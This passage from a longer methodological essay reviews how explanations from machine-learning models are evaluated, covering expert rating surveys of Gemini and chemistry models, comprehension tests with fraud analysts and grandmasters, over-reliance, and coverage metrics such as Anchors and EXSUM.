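| 2 | More incorrect than correct |
| 3 | Mostly correct, with some errors |
| 4 | Almost entirely correct |
| 5 | Perfectly coherent |

The average score was above 4, and most scores were 4 or 5. The astronomers agreed completely on about 120 of the 200 images. For the rest, the median standard deviation was 0.6 points, so the typical disagreement was between neighbouring scores. The astronomers also checked whether the priority Gemini gave each candidate for further observation matched its own description. They disagreed about only one case and found no outright contradictions.

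The 120 agreements are more impressive the more astronomers rated each image, but Stoppa and colleagues do not specify how many did. If each astronomer scored the descriptions at random, giving a 5 to 70% of them, a 4 to 25% and a 3 to 5%, two astronomers would still match on 0.70² + 0.25² + 0.05² ≈ 56% of images, or about 111 out of 200. Twelve would all match on only about 1%. Stoppa and colleagues report neither kappa nor an ICC, but they have published the survey results, so others can calculate both.

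Despite its name, the coherence scale mainly measures correctness. Astronomers cannot separately record that a description is hard to follow, or that it is true but omits the decisive feature. The survey also had no human-written descriptions for comparison. Its title on Zooniverse included the words "AI on trial", so the astronomers knew they were judging descriptions written by an AI.

The astronomers could judge whether the text matched the images, but not why Gemini had chosen the label. The classifier that uses only distance from the detector's edge would do very well in this survey, because the descriptions of its 95 artefacts all match the images.

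Gemini's explanations call for caution because Gemini could produce an expert-sounding description whether or not the features it described determined the label. Its instructions told it that real sources are circular and that streaks are artefacts, and it imitated 15 example descriptions written by astronomers. The instructions also put the label before the explanation in the required output, so if Gemini kept to that order, it had written "real" or "bogus" before it began to explain.

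The astronomers tended to give higher scores to descriptions of correctly labelled candidates than to descriptions of wrongly labelled ones. Stoppa and colleagues take this as a link between accuracy and explanation quality. Part of the link is probably real, because if Gemini mistakes a streak for a round source, both the label and the description will be wrong. But the astronomers may also have marked down accurate descriptions because they disagreed with the conclusion. The example descriptions often end with a verdict, for instance that the features confirm a bogus source, so raters would usually have known Gemini's label.

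To separate these effects, an evaluator could delete the label and the verdict from each description, have the astronomers rate the rest, and only then reveal the label and ask whether it is right. If correctly labelled candidates still scored higher, their descriptions would themselves be better. With only about 13 wrong labels in the sample, though, only a large difference would show up clearly.

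### Gemini's ratings of its own explanations

In the second part of the study, Gemini scored its own descriptions on the same scale, first for the 200 candidates the astronomers had rated and then for the full MeerLICHT set of about 3,200. Low scores were strongly associated with wrong labels in both. To improve the classifier, Stoppa and colleagues reviewed the low-scoring cases, added a few of the difficult ones to Gemini's worked examples, and ran it again. Accuracy rose from 93.4% to about 96.7%, which would cut errors in the full set from about 210 to about 105.

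Here the score flags descriptions that may be wrong. Gemini checks the images again, and a low score means that the second check does not support the first description. This is useful when there are too many candidates for people to check, but it misses any mistake that Gemini makes both times. The score is also not evidence that the descriptions are faithful, because a mismatch between a text and an image can show that a label is wrong without showing what led to that label.

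The size of the improvement is uncertain because Stoppa and colleagues took the difficult examples from the dataset on which they measured accuracy, and they do not report a test on new candidates. About six months later, they repeated the original experiment with five new sets of 15 examples, running each set five times. Google had updated the model in the meantime, and average accuracy was 96.2% without any refinement, so the update alone had brought nearly as large a gain as the refinement. The astronomers had rated descriptions from an earlier version of Gemini with the same name, so a team that relies on such ratings would have to repeat the survey after each update.

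### Separate questions for chemists

A survey with several questions can show where an explanation fails. Hassen, Bernatavicius and colleagues (2025), in *Atom-anchored LLMs speak Chemistry*, used one to evaluate a language model on retrosynthesis, in which a chemist plans how to make a molecule by working backwards to simpler ingredients. Each backward step is called a disconnection. For five published drug-like molecules, Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed 63 disconnections, each with a position in the molecule, the name of a reaction and a written rationale. A chemist from the laboratory that had made the molecule then judged them:

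| Question, in brief | Answered "yes" |
|---|---|
| Is the position chemically plausible? | 57 of 63 (90.5%) |
| Does the reaction name fit the position? | 54 of 63 (85.7%) |
| Is the reasoning scientifically sound? | 46 of 63 (73.0%) |
| Could the step realistically work in a laboratory? | 49 of 63 (77.8%) |
| Has anyone done this step successfully for this molecule? | 16 of 63 (25.4%) |
| Is an important disconnection obviously missing? | 4 of 5 molecules (80.0%) |

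For one molecule, LEI-401, the model's suggestions were better than its reasons. The chemist found all 11 positions plausible and all 11 steps workable, but accepted the reasoning for only seven. For another, LEI-105, the chemist found the reasoning sound in eight of nine cases but only five steps workable. A single rating of overall quality would not have distinguished these two problems.

The last two rows need care. The 25.4% is low partly because the model often proposed several valid reactions for one position, and a laboratory would use only one of them. The 80% is a bad result, because "yes" means that the model missed something, but Hassen and colleagues list it under "accuracy" with the other results. Mixing positively and negatively worded questions can help catch inattentive raters, but the evaluator should reverse the scores for the negative ones before reporting them.

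In a second stage, the model proposed starting materials for 19 positions that the chemists had selected. At least one proposal was chemically correct for 17 of the 19, and 73 of 98 individual proposals were correct. In 11 of the 15 cases where the laboratory had carried out the reaction, the model found the ingredients the laboratory had used. In all seven cases where the model rejected one of its own proposals, its reason was right. Other questions were about reaction templates, general patterns for a type of reaction.

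The chemists also judged the model's reasoning for its correct proposals and accepted it in 17 of 19 cases. For every molecule, the number of times they accepted the reasoning equals the number of positions with a correct proposal. Either the reasoning was sound whenever the answer was right, or the chemists did not judge the two separately. In both cases, the question about the reasoning added no information beyond the question about the answer.

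The chemists knew these molecules better than anyone else, so they were well placed to say what had worked in the laboratory. But with only one chemist per molecule, Hassen and colleagues could not measure agreement between chemists, and a chemist may favour the route he or she took. The 63 judgements are also not independent, because they come from the chemists of only five molecules. None of the questions was about how the model arrived at its suggestion, so even a perfect score would not show whether the explanations were faithful to the model.

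### The Chem-R rubric

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Chem-R*, compared the written reasoning of their chemistry model with that of three others. Chemistry PhDs rated 50 randomly sampled responses without knowing which model had written them. They used a rubric of six items with a description for every score from 0 to 5. For chemical soundness, for example, a 5 means flawless chemistry, a 3 means noticeable errors in a mostly correct text, and a 1 means that the text rests on fundamentally flawed principles. The average scores were:

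| Model | Sound chemistry | Logic | Completeness | Justification | Clarity | Insight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chem-R | 4.75 | 4.85 | 4.20 | 4.28 | 4.65 | 4.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.95 | 4.25 | 3.85 | 4.10 | 4.55 | 3.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.45 | 3.80 | 3.90 | 3.55 | 3.70 | 3.20 |
| ether0 | 2.15 | 2.35 | 1.95 | 2.05 | 2.55 | 1.85 |

The raters found Gemini's reasoning almost as clear as Chem-R's but its chemistry much weaker. Separate items are useful mainly because they reveal such differences. But Chem-R came first and ether0 last on all six items, so a rater's general impression of a response may have influenced every score. Wang and colleagues call the items orthogonal, meaning that each measures an independent quality. To test this, they would need to check whether a response's score on one item largely predicts its scores on the others. They report only averages, with no measure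 of agreement between raters and no margin of error.

The justification item also combines two properties, because a response needs both a correct conclusion and reasoning that supports it to score a 4 or 5. A carefully reasoned response that reaches a wrong answer because of one small mistake cannot score above 3. Chem-R was more accurate than the other models on most of Wang and colleagues' tests, so it had an advantage on this item regardless of the quality of its reasoning.

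Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Chem-R's reasoning is often more structured than that of the other models, and they used blind rating to limit bias. The raters may still have recognised its style or simply liked it. Chem-R learned to reason from examples for which another model received each problem with the correct answer and wrote out a solution "as if you are deducing the answer from scratch". Wang and colleagues kept only solutions from which the model could recover the answer, so the steps did lead to it. But the solutions were still designed to look like an expert's deduction, and that appearance is much of what the rubric rewards.

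### Small surveys

Percentages can make a small survey look more precise than it is. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) presents a program that schedules hospital nurses and explains its choices. The program follows policies, such as nurses' preferred shifts, and receives a penalty for each violation. When a user asks why it made a choice, the program tries the alternative and reports which policies the alternative would violate.

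Twelve people read two of these explanations. For each one, 75% said it made sense without rereading. On a five-point scale of understanding, 11 people chose 4 or 5 for the first explanation and 10 did for the second. Fewer were satisfied with the amount of information. Three wanted more from the first explanation and five from the second.

The 75% stands for nine people. A 95% Wilson interval gives the range of true percentages that are reasonably compatible with such a result. For a share p among n people, with z = 1.96, it is:

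[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.75 and n = 12, the interval runs from about 47% to 91%, so the explanations might make immediate sense to nearly all readers or to slightly less than half. If 90 out of 120 people had given the same answer, the interval would be about 67% to 82%. Including a second explanation does not make the sample larger, because the same 12 people read both.

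The interval is also valid only if the participants are a random sample of the intended readers. Merhout and Inclezan do not describe them as nurses, hospital managers or any other kind of domain expert, so the result may not carry over to the people who would use the schedule. Surveys of specialists can be even smaller. Barbu, Domnich and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Commonalities in Explanation Frameworks*, asked three doctors which forms of explanation they preferred. Even if all three had given the same answer, the interval would run from 44% to 100%.

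The nurse survey had another problem that a larger sample would not have solved. The second explanation stated that "all possible schedules" with a nurse called Howard on the day shift would violate a policy. The program had not established this, because it stopped searching after a time limit of five seconds and reported the violation in the best schedule it had found. Nobody answered that the explanation made no sense, and most participants felt that they understood it well, but people can feel that they understand a statement even when it is unsupported. To notice the problem, participants would have needed to know how the search had ended.

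## Testing what experts can do with an explanation

A comprehension test checks whether people understand an explanation, whereas the nurse-scheduling survey recorded whether they felt they did. The conclusions such a test supports depend on the task and the comparison group.

### Five tasks and what to compare them with

| Task | Example | What success shows | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
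| Predict the model's output on a new case | After studying 20 explained labels, an astronomer predicts the label of another candidate | She knows something about how the model behaves | People who studied the same 20 labels without explanations |
| Predict how the output changes with the input | She says whether the label would change if the source were further from the detector's edge | She knows which features the model depends on | The same |
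| Detect a model error | She marks each label as right or wrong | She can tell when to trust the model | People who see the images and labels only |
| Make a better decision | She decides which candidates deserve an hour on a larger telescope | The explanation is useful in her job | People who see the images only, and people who see the images and labels |
| Solve new problems unaided | She labels candidates without the model | She has learned something about the subject | People who practised for as long without explanations |

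Simulatability is how well a person can predict what a model will do. It is hard to measure when the model is accurate. If the telescope classifier is right about 98 of 100 candidates, an astronomer who knows nothing about it can predict 98 of its labels by judging the images correctly herself. The test therefore needs plenty of cases that the model gets wrong, such as the five supernovae near the detector's edge. An explanation can also reveal the model's label, as in "Labelled *artefact* because the source is elongated", so the evaluator should either remove the label or show explanations only for earlier cases.

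Questions about changes to the input are more revealing. The astronomer who has read only about streaks and spikes would answer them wrongly, because she does not know that moving a streak away from the detector's edge changes its label.

An error-detection test must include correct labels as well as wrong ones. Otherwise an astronomer who distrusts every label will get a perfect score.

A test of whether explanations improve decisions needs a group that sees the model's output without an explanation, because the output alone may account for any improvement. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, criticise an earlier study of five anaesthesiologists for lacking this comparison. The doctors were better at anticipating low blood oxygen during surgery when they had a model's explained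 predictions, but the researchers compared this only with having no predictions, so the result doesn't show whether the explanations contributed to the improvement.

People who receive explanations also tend to spend longer on the material, so the comparison group needs something to do in that time. In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how well 60 people who were not AI experts understood explanations of image classifiers, then divided them into three groups of 20. One group questioned a chatbot trained to discuss such explanations, another questioned an ordinary chatbot, and the third read about the explanations on its own. In a second test, the group with the specially trained chatbot had improved the most. Since the third group spent the time reading, extra study time is unlikely to explain the difference.

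### Length and complexity

In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), Narayanan, Chen and colleagues investigated what makes a set of rules hard to use. They recruited 600 online workers and invented two settings, one about recipes for alien customers and one about medicines for alien patients. The workers couldn't know in advance what an alien should eat or take, so they had to rely on the rules. They saw an alien's circumstances or symptoms, a set of rules that supposedly came from a learned model, and a recommendation, and judged whether the recommendation followed from the rules. The researchers had written the rules by hand to control their length and complexity.

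The analysis covered the 452 workers who had passed a set of practice questions. Each extra line of rules added three to four seconds to the time a worker needed. Each newly defined concept, such as "windy" for "coughing or checking the news", added about five seconds in the medical setting and eight in the recipe setting. Workers also liked longer explanations less, but length and complexity had little effect on their accuracy.

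Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, extended the experiment. They recruited 900 online workers, kept 367, and added two tasks. In one, workers made the recommendation themselves. In the other, they judged whether a change in the alien's circumstances would make a recommendation right or wrong. A new concept added about six seconds to the response time, and an extra line added about one. Surprisingly, workers answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept each time than when the rules defined it once and then used its name.

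Complexity again had no significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because the researchers told the workers to put accuracy before speed. The type of question mattered more. In the experiments on length, the workers' odds of answering correctly were about a fifth as high when the question was about a change as when they had to make a recommendation. An evaluator who used only the easier task could overestimate how well readers understood the rules.

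Spending several seconds on each unfamiliar term would seriously slow an astronomer who has one minute per candidate. But neither experiment shows that explanations help, because every group had the rules and the workers could not have answered without them. The workers also had no expertise that could interfere with their reading.

Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023), in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, trained a model to sort Boston homes into three price classes. In a trial run, participants relied on their existing beliefs about crime rates and house prices instead of reading the explanation, so the researchers renamed the features F1 to F5. This tests the explanation more cleanly, but it also prevents participants from applying the knowledge that an expert would use at work.

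The 46 participants had experience in data science and machine learning. Of these, 24 received explanations from LIME, which fits a simple model to the original model's behaviour around a single case, and 22 from SHAP, which divides a prediction into contributions from each feature. Participants understood SHAP's explanations significantly less well when the model had come close to predicting another class. With either method, they became better at predicting the model's output after seeing explanations of wrong labels and of cases with a different outcome. A test with only clear, correctly labelled cases would not have shown either effect.

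### Game rules that helped and harmed

Explanations can also make people perform worse. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) measure the effect of explanations as the accuracy of people who receive both examples and explanations minus the accuracy of people who learn from examples alone, and they count explanations as harmful when the difference is negative.

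The researchers used a disguised version of noughts and crosses in which players occupy territories on three islands. A program had learned rules for winning, and the researchers translated these into text and pictures. Online participants first chose moves in 15 positions. They then trained on more positions, where everyone saw the right answers but only half also saw the explanations. Finally, they chose moves in 15 rotated or mirrored versions of the original positions. The main analysis covers 58 people with middling scores in the first test, 29 in each group.

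The effect depended on how far ahead the player had to look:

- **Win in one move:** the explanations made no significant difference.
- **Win in two moves:** people with explanations did better (p = 0.028). The rule is short. Make a move that gives you two unblocked pairs and leaves your opponent with none.
- **Win in three moves:** people with explanations got worse (p = 0.005) and finished behind those who had taught themselves. This rule has seven clauses and requires the player to think through the opponent's reply.

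Ai and colleagues conclude that a rule helps only if it is short enough to learn and takes less effort to apply than working out the move directly. Learners given explanations apparently learned part of the longer rule and applied it badly. However, the researchers used what participants in the same experiment wrote about their strategies to estimate how long a rule people can learn, so the theory still needs to be tested on new people. Three earlier experiments with ordinary noughts and crosses had shown no consistent effect, and a sample of nine students, only two of whom had taught themselves, was too small to support a conclusion.

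The written answers also show that people can do things they cannot describe. Nobody explained well how to win in three moves, yet online participants had chosen the right move in about half of the positions they wrote about.

### Grandmasters and AlphaZero

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), four of the world's strongest chess players studied material from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers searched its internal activity for patterns, or concepts, that influenced its plans. They kept those that were absent from human games and that another program could learn from, then selected positions in which each concept mattered.

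The grandmasters first solved a set of these puzzles. They then studied AlphaZero's move and calculations for the same positions, with no description of the concept in words, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Each player had 12 or 16 puzzles per stage, so the published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
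|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together, the four players improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. Each of them improved, though one solved only one more puzzle than before. The researchers describe no comparison group, and they acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty, so the second set may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have learned to choose stranger moves in general, rather than learning the concepts, after seeing a dozen solutions that they called "not natural" or "something new".

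To rule this out, a control group of grandmasters could study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions and then take the same final test. Half of the players in each group should also get the two sets of puzzles in reverse order.

The scoring may also hide some learning. In the final stage, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but played another, which counted as wrong. In one example, a grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed AlphaZero's move in a different puzzle afterwards. Schut and colleagues suggest that this concept, which involves valuing space over material, may need more examples.

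### Fraud analysts at work

Two studies tested the same three professional fraud analysts on their usual work of reviewing online purchases that a model flags as suspicious but not suspicious enough to reject automatically. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus and colleagues, 2021), the analysts approved or declined 1,300 purchases, half of them fraudulent. Their accuracy was about 62% when they saw only the purchase details, about 51% when they also saw the model's risk score, and about 57% to 60%, depending on the explanation method, when they saw the details, the score and an explanation of the score.

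The explanations seemed to undo some of the damage the score had done, but the difference between the score alone and the score with an explanation was not statistically significant. Amarasinghe and colleagues later described it as significant. The three methods, LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, each listed six features, and LIME and TreeInterpreter shared fewer than a quarter of these on average. The analysts did about equally well with either of these two methods, even though they gave largely different explanations for the same score. This is another reason not to treat good performance as evidence of faithfulness.

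Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the study in a more realistic setting. About 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, as in the company's real data, and analysts could pass a doubtful case to a senior colleague. Each condition had 500 purchases. Two conditions used fake explanations, which listed either random features or irrelevant ones such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

The researchers also replaced accuracy with the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lost. Approving a fraudulent $100 order counted as a loss of $300, including penalties and the risk of attracting more fraud. Blocking a legitimate $100 order counted as a loss of $80, because the customer might pay another way but might also never return. The results were:

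| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details | 76.6% | 48.6% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Details and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 8.9% | 51 |
| With SHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 9.7% | 67 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 10.0% | 66 |
| With LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 11.6% | 58 |
| With random features | 82.7% | 38.7% | 9.0% | 56 |
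| With irrelevant features | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% | 62 |

The score made the analysts faster and more accurate. Adding explanations did not significantly improve on that and slowed the analysts down, and fake explanations worked about as well as real ones. LIME had the highest accuracy but also the largest loss of revenue, because accuracy counts all errors equally. With 15% fraud, an analyst who approved everything would be 85% accurate without catching any fraud.

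The explanations may still have had an effect. There were only about 75 frauds in each condition, so a small benefit or harm could have gone unnoticed. The analysts also worked through the conditions in a fixed order, starting with the purchase details, then the score, then SHAP and the other explanations, and ending with the fake ones. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts gradually learned to ignore explanations, which would have made the fake ones look better.

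The analysts said they were sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME, compared with 24% with the score alone, although their decisions were no better.

### Why people overestimate their understanding

People believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it or use what they know. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the illusion in 147 people, most of whom had little practical knowledge of AI. Forty took part with a moderator and 107 online. Participants studied a model's predictions of whether borrowers would default, with colours showing how much each fact about a borrower had raised or lowered the predicted risk. At several points they rated their understanding from 1 to 7.

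In the online group, the average rating rose from 4.33 to 4.75 when the explanations appeared. Participants then answered eight questions about what the model would predict, and the rating barely changed. After they saw their results, it fell to 3.64, below where it was before the explanations. They had answered an average of 2.66 questions correctly, and the moderated group 2.85. Guessing would have given about 1.87 correct answers, since six questions had five options and two had three (6/5 + 2/3).

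The participants had therefore learned something about the model, but less than they thought. Nobody took the test without the explanations, so it is unknown how much the participants learned from them.

Chromik and colleagues list four causes of the illusion from earlier psychological research, and each could affect an astronomer who reads about the telescope classifier. She may overestimate how much she will remember once the explanation is gone. She may assume that because she can name the parts, such as elongation and brightness, she knows how they combine. She has no clear idea what complete understanding would involve, so she cannot tell how far she is from it. People also get little practice at explaining complicated things, so they seldom discover the gaps in their understanding.

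Readers also add things the explanation never stated. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 online participants four kinds of explanation. For each, participants judged one statement about something the explanation conveyed and another about something it left open. Suppose an explanation reads, "If the source had been rounder, the label would have been *real*". It follows that a particular change in shape would have changed the label, but not that shape is the most important feature.

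People best understood lists of important features and pictures of the boundary between labels, but they also read too much into these explanations most often. Those who did were more confident than those who recognised what was missing. Xuan and colleagues used accurate explanations of simple models, so the errors came from the readers' inferences rather than from false statements in the explanations.

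A comprehension test should therefore include some questions whose correct answer is "this cannot be determined from the explanation". The evaluator should also record how confident people are in each answer, and ask them to rate their understanding again after they see their results.

### When the average hides over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. An average score can hide this. In an invented example, twelve astronomers label candidates as real or artefact. Each sees the images and the classifier's label for 20 candidates, then the same information plus an explanation for 20 similar ones. Each condition has 240 answers, and the classifier's label is wrong for 40 of them.

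| | Correct with label only | Correct with label and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right (200 answers) | 150 (75%) | 190 (95%) |
| Classifier wrong (40 answers) | 10 (25%) | 2 (5%) |
| All 240 answers | 160 (67%) | 192 (80%) |

Overall accuracy rose by 13 percentage points with explanations, but the astronomers got no better at telling the classifier's right labels from its wrong ones. There are only two possible labels, so an astronomer who is wrong about a mislabelled candidate has agreed with the classifier. The astronomers accepted 30 of the 40 wrong labels (75%) without explanations and 38 (95%) with them. They accepted right labels at the same rates, so the explanations made them agree more often whether or not the classifier was right. They would have scored 200 out of 240, or 83%, by accepting every label without looking.

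The size of the gain depends on how often the classifier is right. If it is right for a share q of the answers, accuracy changes by

0.20q − 0.20(1 − q) = 0.20(2q − 1).

In the example, q is 5/6 and the gain is 13 points. If the evaluator had chosen a set of candidates half of which the classifier mislabelled, the same behaviour would have produced no gain.

The average also gives every error the same weight. Suppose the eight additional errors are missed supernovae, and the 40 errors avoided would each have wasted an hour of telescope time. If a missed supernova is 50 times as bad as a wasted hour, as in the earlier example, the explanations save 40 hours but do as much harm as wasting 400. The evaluator should therefore report results separately for right and wrong labels, and weight errors by the harm they do.

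The 240 answers in each condition are also not independent, because they come from only 12 people. If they were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the gain would run from about 6 to 21 points. But suppose eight astronomers already trusted the classifier and scored 16 out of 20 in both conditions, while the other four distrusted it and rose from 8 to 16. The totals would still be 160 and 192, but four people would account for the whole gain, and an interval based on the 12 individual changes would run from about 1 to 26 points.

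Answers about the same candidate are related too. If four astronomers judge each candidate, the 40 answers on wrong labels concern only ten candidates, and two persuasive explanations could account for all eight additional errors. A mixed-effects regression deals with both problems by allowing for differences between people and between candidates, but it cannot make up for having very few people or very few candidates.

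Longer explanations may make over-reliance worse. Lage and colleagues cite a study of clinical decision-support systems in which very detailed explanations increased both trust and over-reliance. Short or missing explanations prevented over-reliance but reduced trust. An evaluator who measured only trust would have preferred the detailed explanations.

### Objections to comprehension tests

Tests with experts take a lot of time. Based on the reported times, the 3,500 decisions in the second fraud study would have taken about 61 hours, or about 20 per analyst. This probably overstates the analysts' own work, because the researchers added ten minutes for every case passed to a senior colleague. A company can spend that time before it adopts a system for daily use, but a researcher who wants to compare dozens of methods cannot. Tests with online workers cost less and can show which layouts are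 slow to read, but they cannot show whether an astronomer will recognise that an explanation has missed a diffraction spike.

There may also be too few experts to divide into groups. Both teams in the fraud studies therefore assigned purchases rather than analysts to the conditions, so that each analyst's results could be compared across conditions. This removes differences in skill between groups, but practice and fatigue can still affect the results if everyone goes through the conditions in the same order. Even with a better order, three analysts at one company cannot represent all analysts.

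Another objection is that the tasks are artificial. Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that hardly anyone has to predict a model's output at work, and they cite an experiment in which success at predicting outputs did not predict whether explanations helped people with a real task. Lage and colleagues defend artificial settings because prior knowledge would otherwise make it impossible to tell what people had learned from the explanation. If explanations fail to improve real decisions, a simulation test can also show whether people misunderstood them or understood them but found nothing useful.

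Some experts also have to predict the model's behavior as part of their job. For example, astronomers who cannot check every label have to decide in advance which kinds of candidate the classifier is likely to get wrong.

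## Measuring how many decisions are explained

Comprehension tests take too much expert time to repeat for every new version of a model, so evaluators also use proxy metrics. One of the simplest is decision coverage, the share of the model's decisions that receive an explanation. A computer can calculate it in seconds, but the result depends heavily on how the evaluator counts.

### One night of alerts

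Suppose a classifier sorts 1,000 alerts into artefacts, variable stars and explosive transients such as supernovae. A separate program tries to explain each label but sometimes returns nothing.

| Label | Alerts | With an explanation | Coverage | Weight per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artefact | 940 | 931 | 99% | 1 |
| Variable star | 50 | 17 | 34% | 5 |
| Explosive transient | 10 | 2 | 20% | 100 |

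At least four figures could describe this result:

| Measure | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain coverage | (931 + 17 + 2) / 1,000 = 95% | If an astronomer opens an alert at random, how likely is she to find an explanation? |
| Coverage of transients | 2 / 10 = 20% | How often does she find one when the label is "explosive transient"? |
| Average over classes | (99% + 34% + 20%) / 3 = 51% | How well does the program do on a typical class, however rare the class is? |
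| Weighted coverage | (1 × 931 + 5 × 17 + 100 × 2) / (1 × 940 + 5 × 50 + 100 × 10) = 1,216 / 2,190 ≈ 56% | How much of what the users wanted explained did the program explain? |

Weighted coverage is the general form. If eᵢ is 1 when decision i has an explanation and 0 when it does not, and wᵢ is the decision's weight, then

coverage = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

Equal weights give plain coverage. Giving each alert a weight of one divided by the size of its class gives the average over classes.

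Plain coverage depends almost entirely on how many artefacts a program explains. A program that explained every artefact and nothing else would score 94%. If the program in the example explained all ten transients, its plain coverage would rise only from 95.0% to 95.8%, while its weighted coverage would rise from 56% to 92%.

The average over classes is more sensitive to rare classes, but it counts variable stars as much as supernovae. The weights correct this if the users chose them before seeing any explanations. Here, the weights make one transient count as much as 100 artefacts.

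As a result, ten alerts carry 46% of the total weight, and the weighted figure is much less certain than one would expect from a sample of 1,000. The 95% Wilson interval for two out of ten runs from about 6% to 51%. If nothing else changed, weighted coverage would be 49% with coverage of transients at the low end of that range and 70% with it at the high end. The evaluator should therefore publish the counts for each class along with any combined figure.

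The classes in this example are the classifier's labels, which may be wrong. If the classifier labels a supernova as an artefact, the alert counts among the 940 and has a weight of 1, although it may be the one that most needs an explanation. The separate class for "artefact" labels with serious consequences, described earlier, is meant to catch such cases.

### The coverage of a single rule

"Coverage" usually means something else in research on rules as explanations. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced a method now known as Anchors, which explains a single decision with an if-then rule. If an input meets the rule's conditions, the model almost always gives the same output, whatever the rest of the input contains. One rule for an income model was that if a person has no education beyond high school, the model predicts that they earn $50,000 or less.

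Let f be the model, x the input whose output needs explaining, A the rule, and z another input drawn from some chosen distribution. Then

precision(A) = P(f(z) = f(x), given that z meets A)

coverage(A) = P(z meets A).

Precision is how often the model gives the same output when the rule applies, and coverage is how often the rule applies. Neither depends on whether the model's output is correct.

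Suppose the classifier labels a streak an artefact, and the explanation is "the source is more than three times as long as it is wide". If 400 of the 1,000 alerts meet this condition and the classifier labels 396 of them artefacts, the rule has a precision of 99% and a coverage of 40%. If the rule also specifies the streak's exact brightness and exact position on the detector, only that streak meets all three conditions, so coverage falls to 0.1%. Precision rises to 100%, but only because the streak's label is now compared only with itself. Ribeiro and colleagues call such a rule perfectly precise yet useless.

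Each added condition can only reduce the number of inputs that a rule covers. Anchors therefore sets a minimum precision, typically 95%, and looks for the rule with the largest coverage that reaches it, an aim stated in the documentation for Alibi, a software library that includes the method. The 2016 version looked for the shortest rule instead. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) report in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* that the standard software for text still does so, because calculating coverage can be slow and requires a collection of texts. They also note that when the model is confident, several rules may qualify and the software picks one at random. Two runs on the same decision can therefore give rules with different coverage.

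Decision coverage and rule coverage can differ widely. If each of the 1,000 alerts came with a rule that fitted only that alert, decision coverage would be 100% and average rule coverage would be 0.1%. An astronomer would have an explanation for every label but couldn't use the rules to predict how the classifier would label the next alert.

### Rules in practice

Ribeiro and colleagues tested their method on two datasets, one about income and one about whether patients return to hospital. For each, they trained a model made of 400 decision trees and picked the two rules that together covered the most cases. The two rules covered 65% of cases in the income data and 81% in the hospital data. The researchers note that both models behaved simply over much of their input, which suits the method.

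They also compared the rules with LIME. LIME does not specify how far from a given case its explanation holds, so they assumed that it held for every case within a set distance and tried several distances. At any level of coverage, the rules were more precise. However, a computer applied both kinds of explanation, so the experiment doesn't show how far people would extend them.

Coverage was much lower in an astronomical application. Pasquato, Trevisan and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable machine learning for finding intermediate-mass black holes*, trained a model on simulated globular clusters (dense balls of old stars) to predict which clusters contain a black hole of at least 100 solar masses. They applied it to 161 real clusters in the Milky Way and used Anchors to explain the results. For NGC 5986, the rule required a high luminosity, a small overall radius and a large core. It had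 a precision of 1.000 and a coverage of 0.006. The other rules they list mostly have a precision above 0.9 and a coverage of no more than about 0.07.

The published coverages include 0.6%, 1.2% and 1.9%, which correspond to one, two and three of the 161 clusters. The rule for NGC 5986 therefore probably fits no other real cluster, so it is almost no help in predicting what the model will do with another one. An astronomer can still check whether its conditions make physical sense, and Pasquato and colleagues consider such rules useful for planning observations of a particular cluster.

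They also warn that rules for close calls can have very low coverage, and that sometimes no suitable rule exists. A missing rule also lowers decision coverage, so if a program returns nothing for 5% of decisions, those may be the most difficult 5%.

### Catch-all explanations

The easiest way to raise decision coverage is to write one sentence that fits every decision. In the alerts example, 50 labels have no explanation. If the program gives each of them the sentence "The classifier chose this label because of patterns in the images", all four coverage figures rise to 100%. The sentence is true, but the astronomer learns nothing from it about any particular alert.

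Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, developed measures that expose this problem. They studied a model that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative, and they used SHAP to give each word a score between −1 and 1 for its contribution to the result. People who look at a few such scores tend to generalise, for example by concluding that strongly positive words always have high scores. Zhou and colleagues turn each generalisation into a rule with two parts, which are the words it applies to and the range in which their scores should fall. They then calculate three quantities:

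- **Coverage** is the share of all words to which the rule applies.
- **Validity** is the share of those words whose scores really fall in the range.
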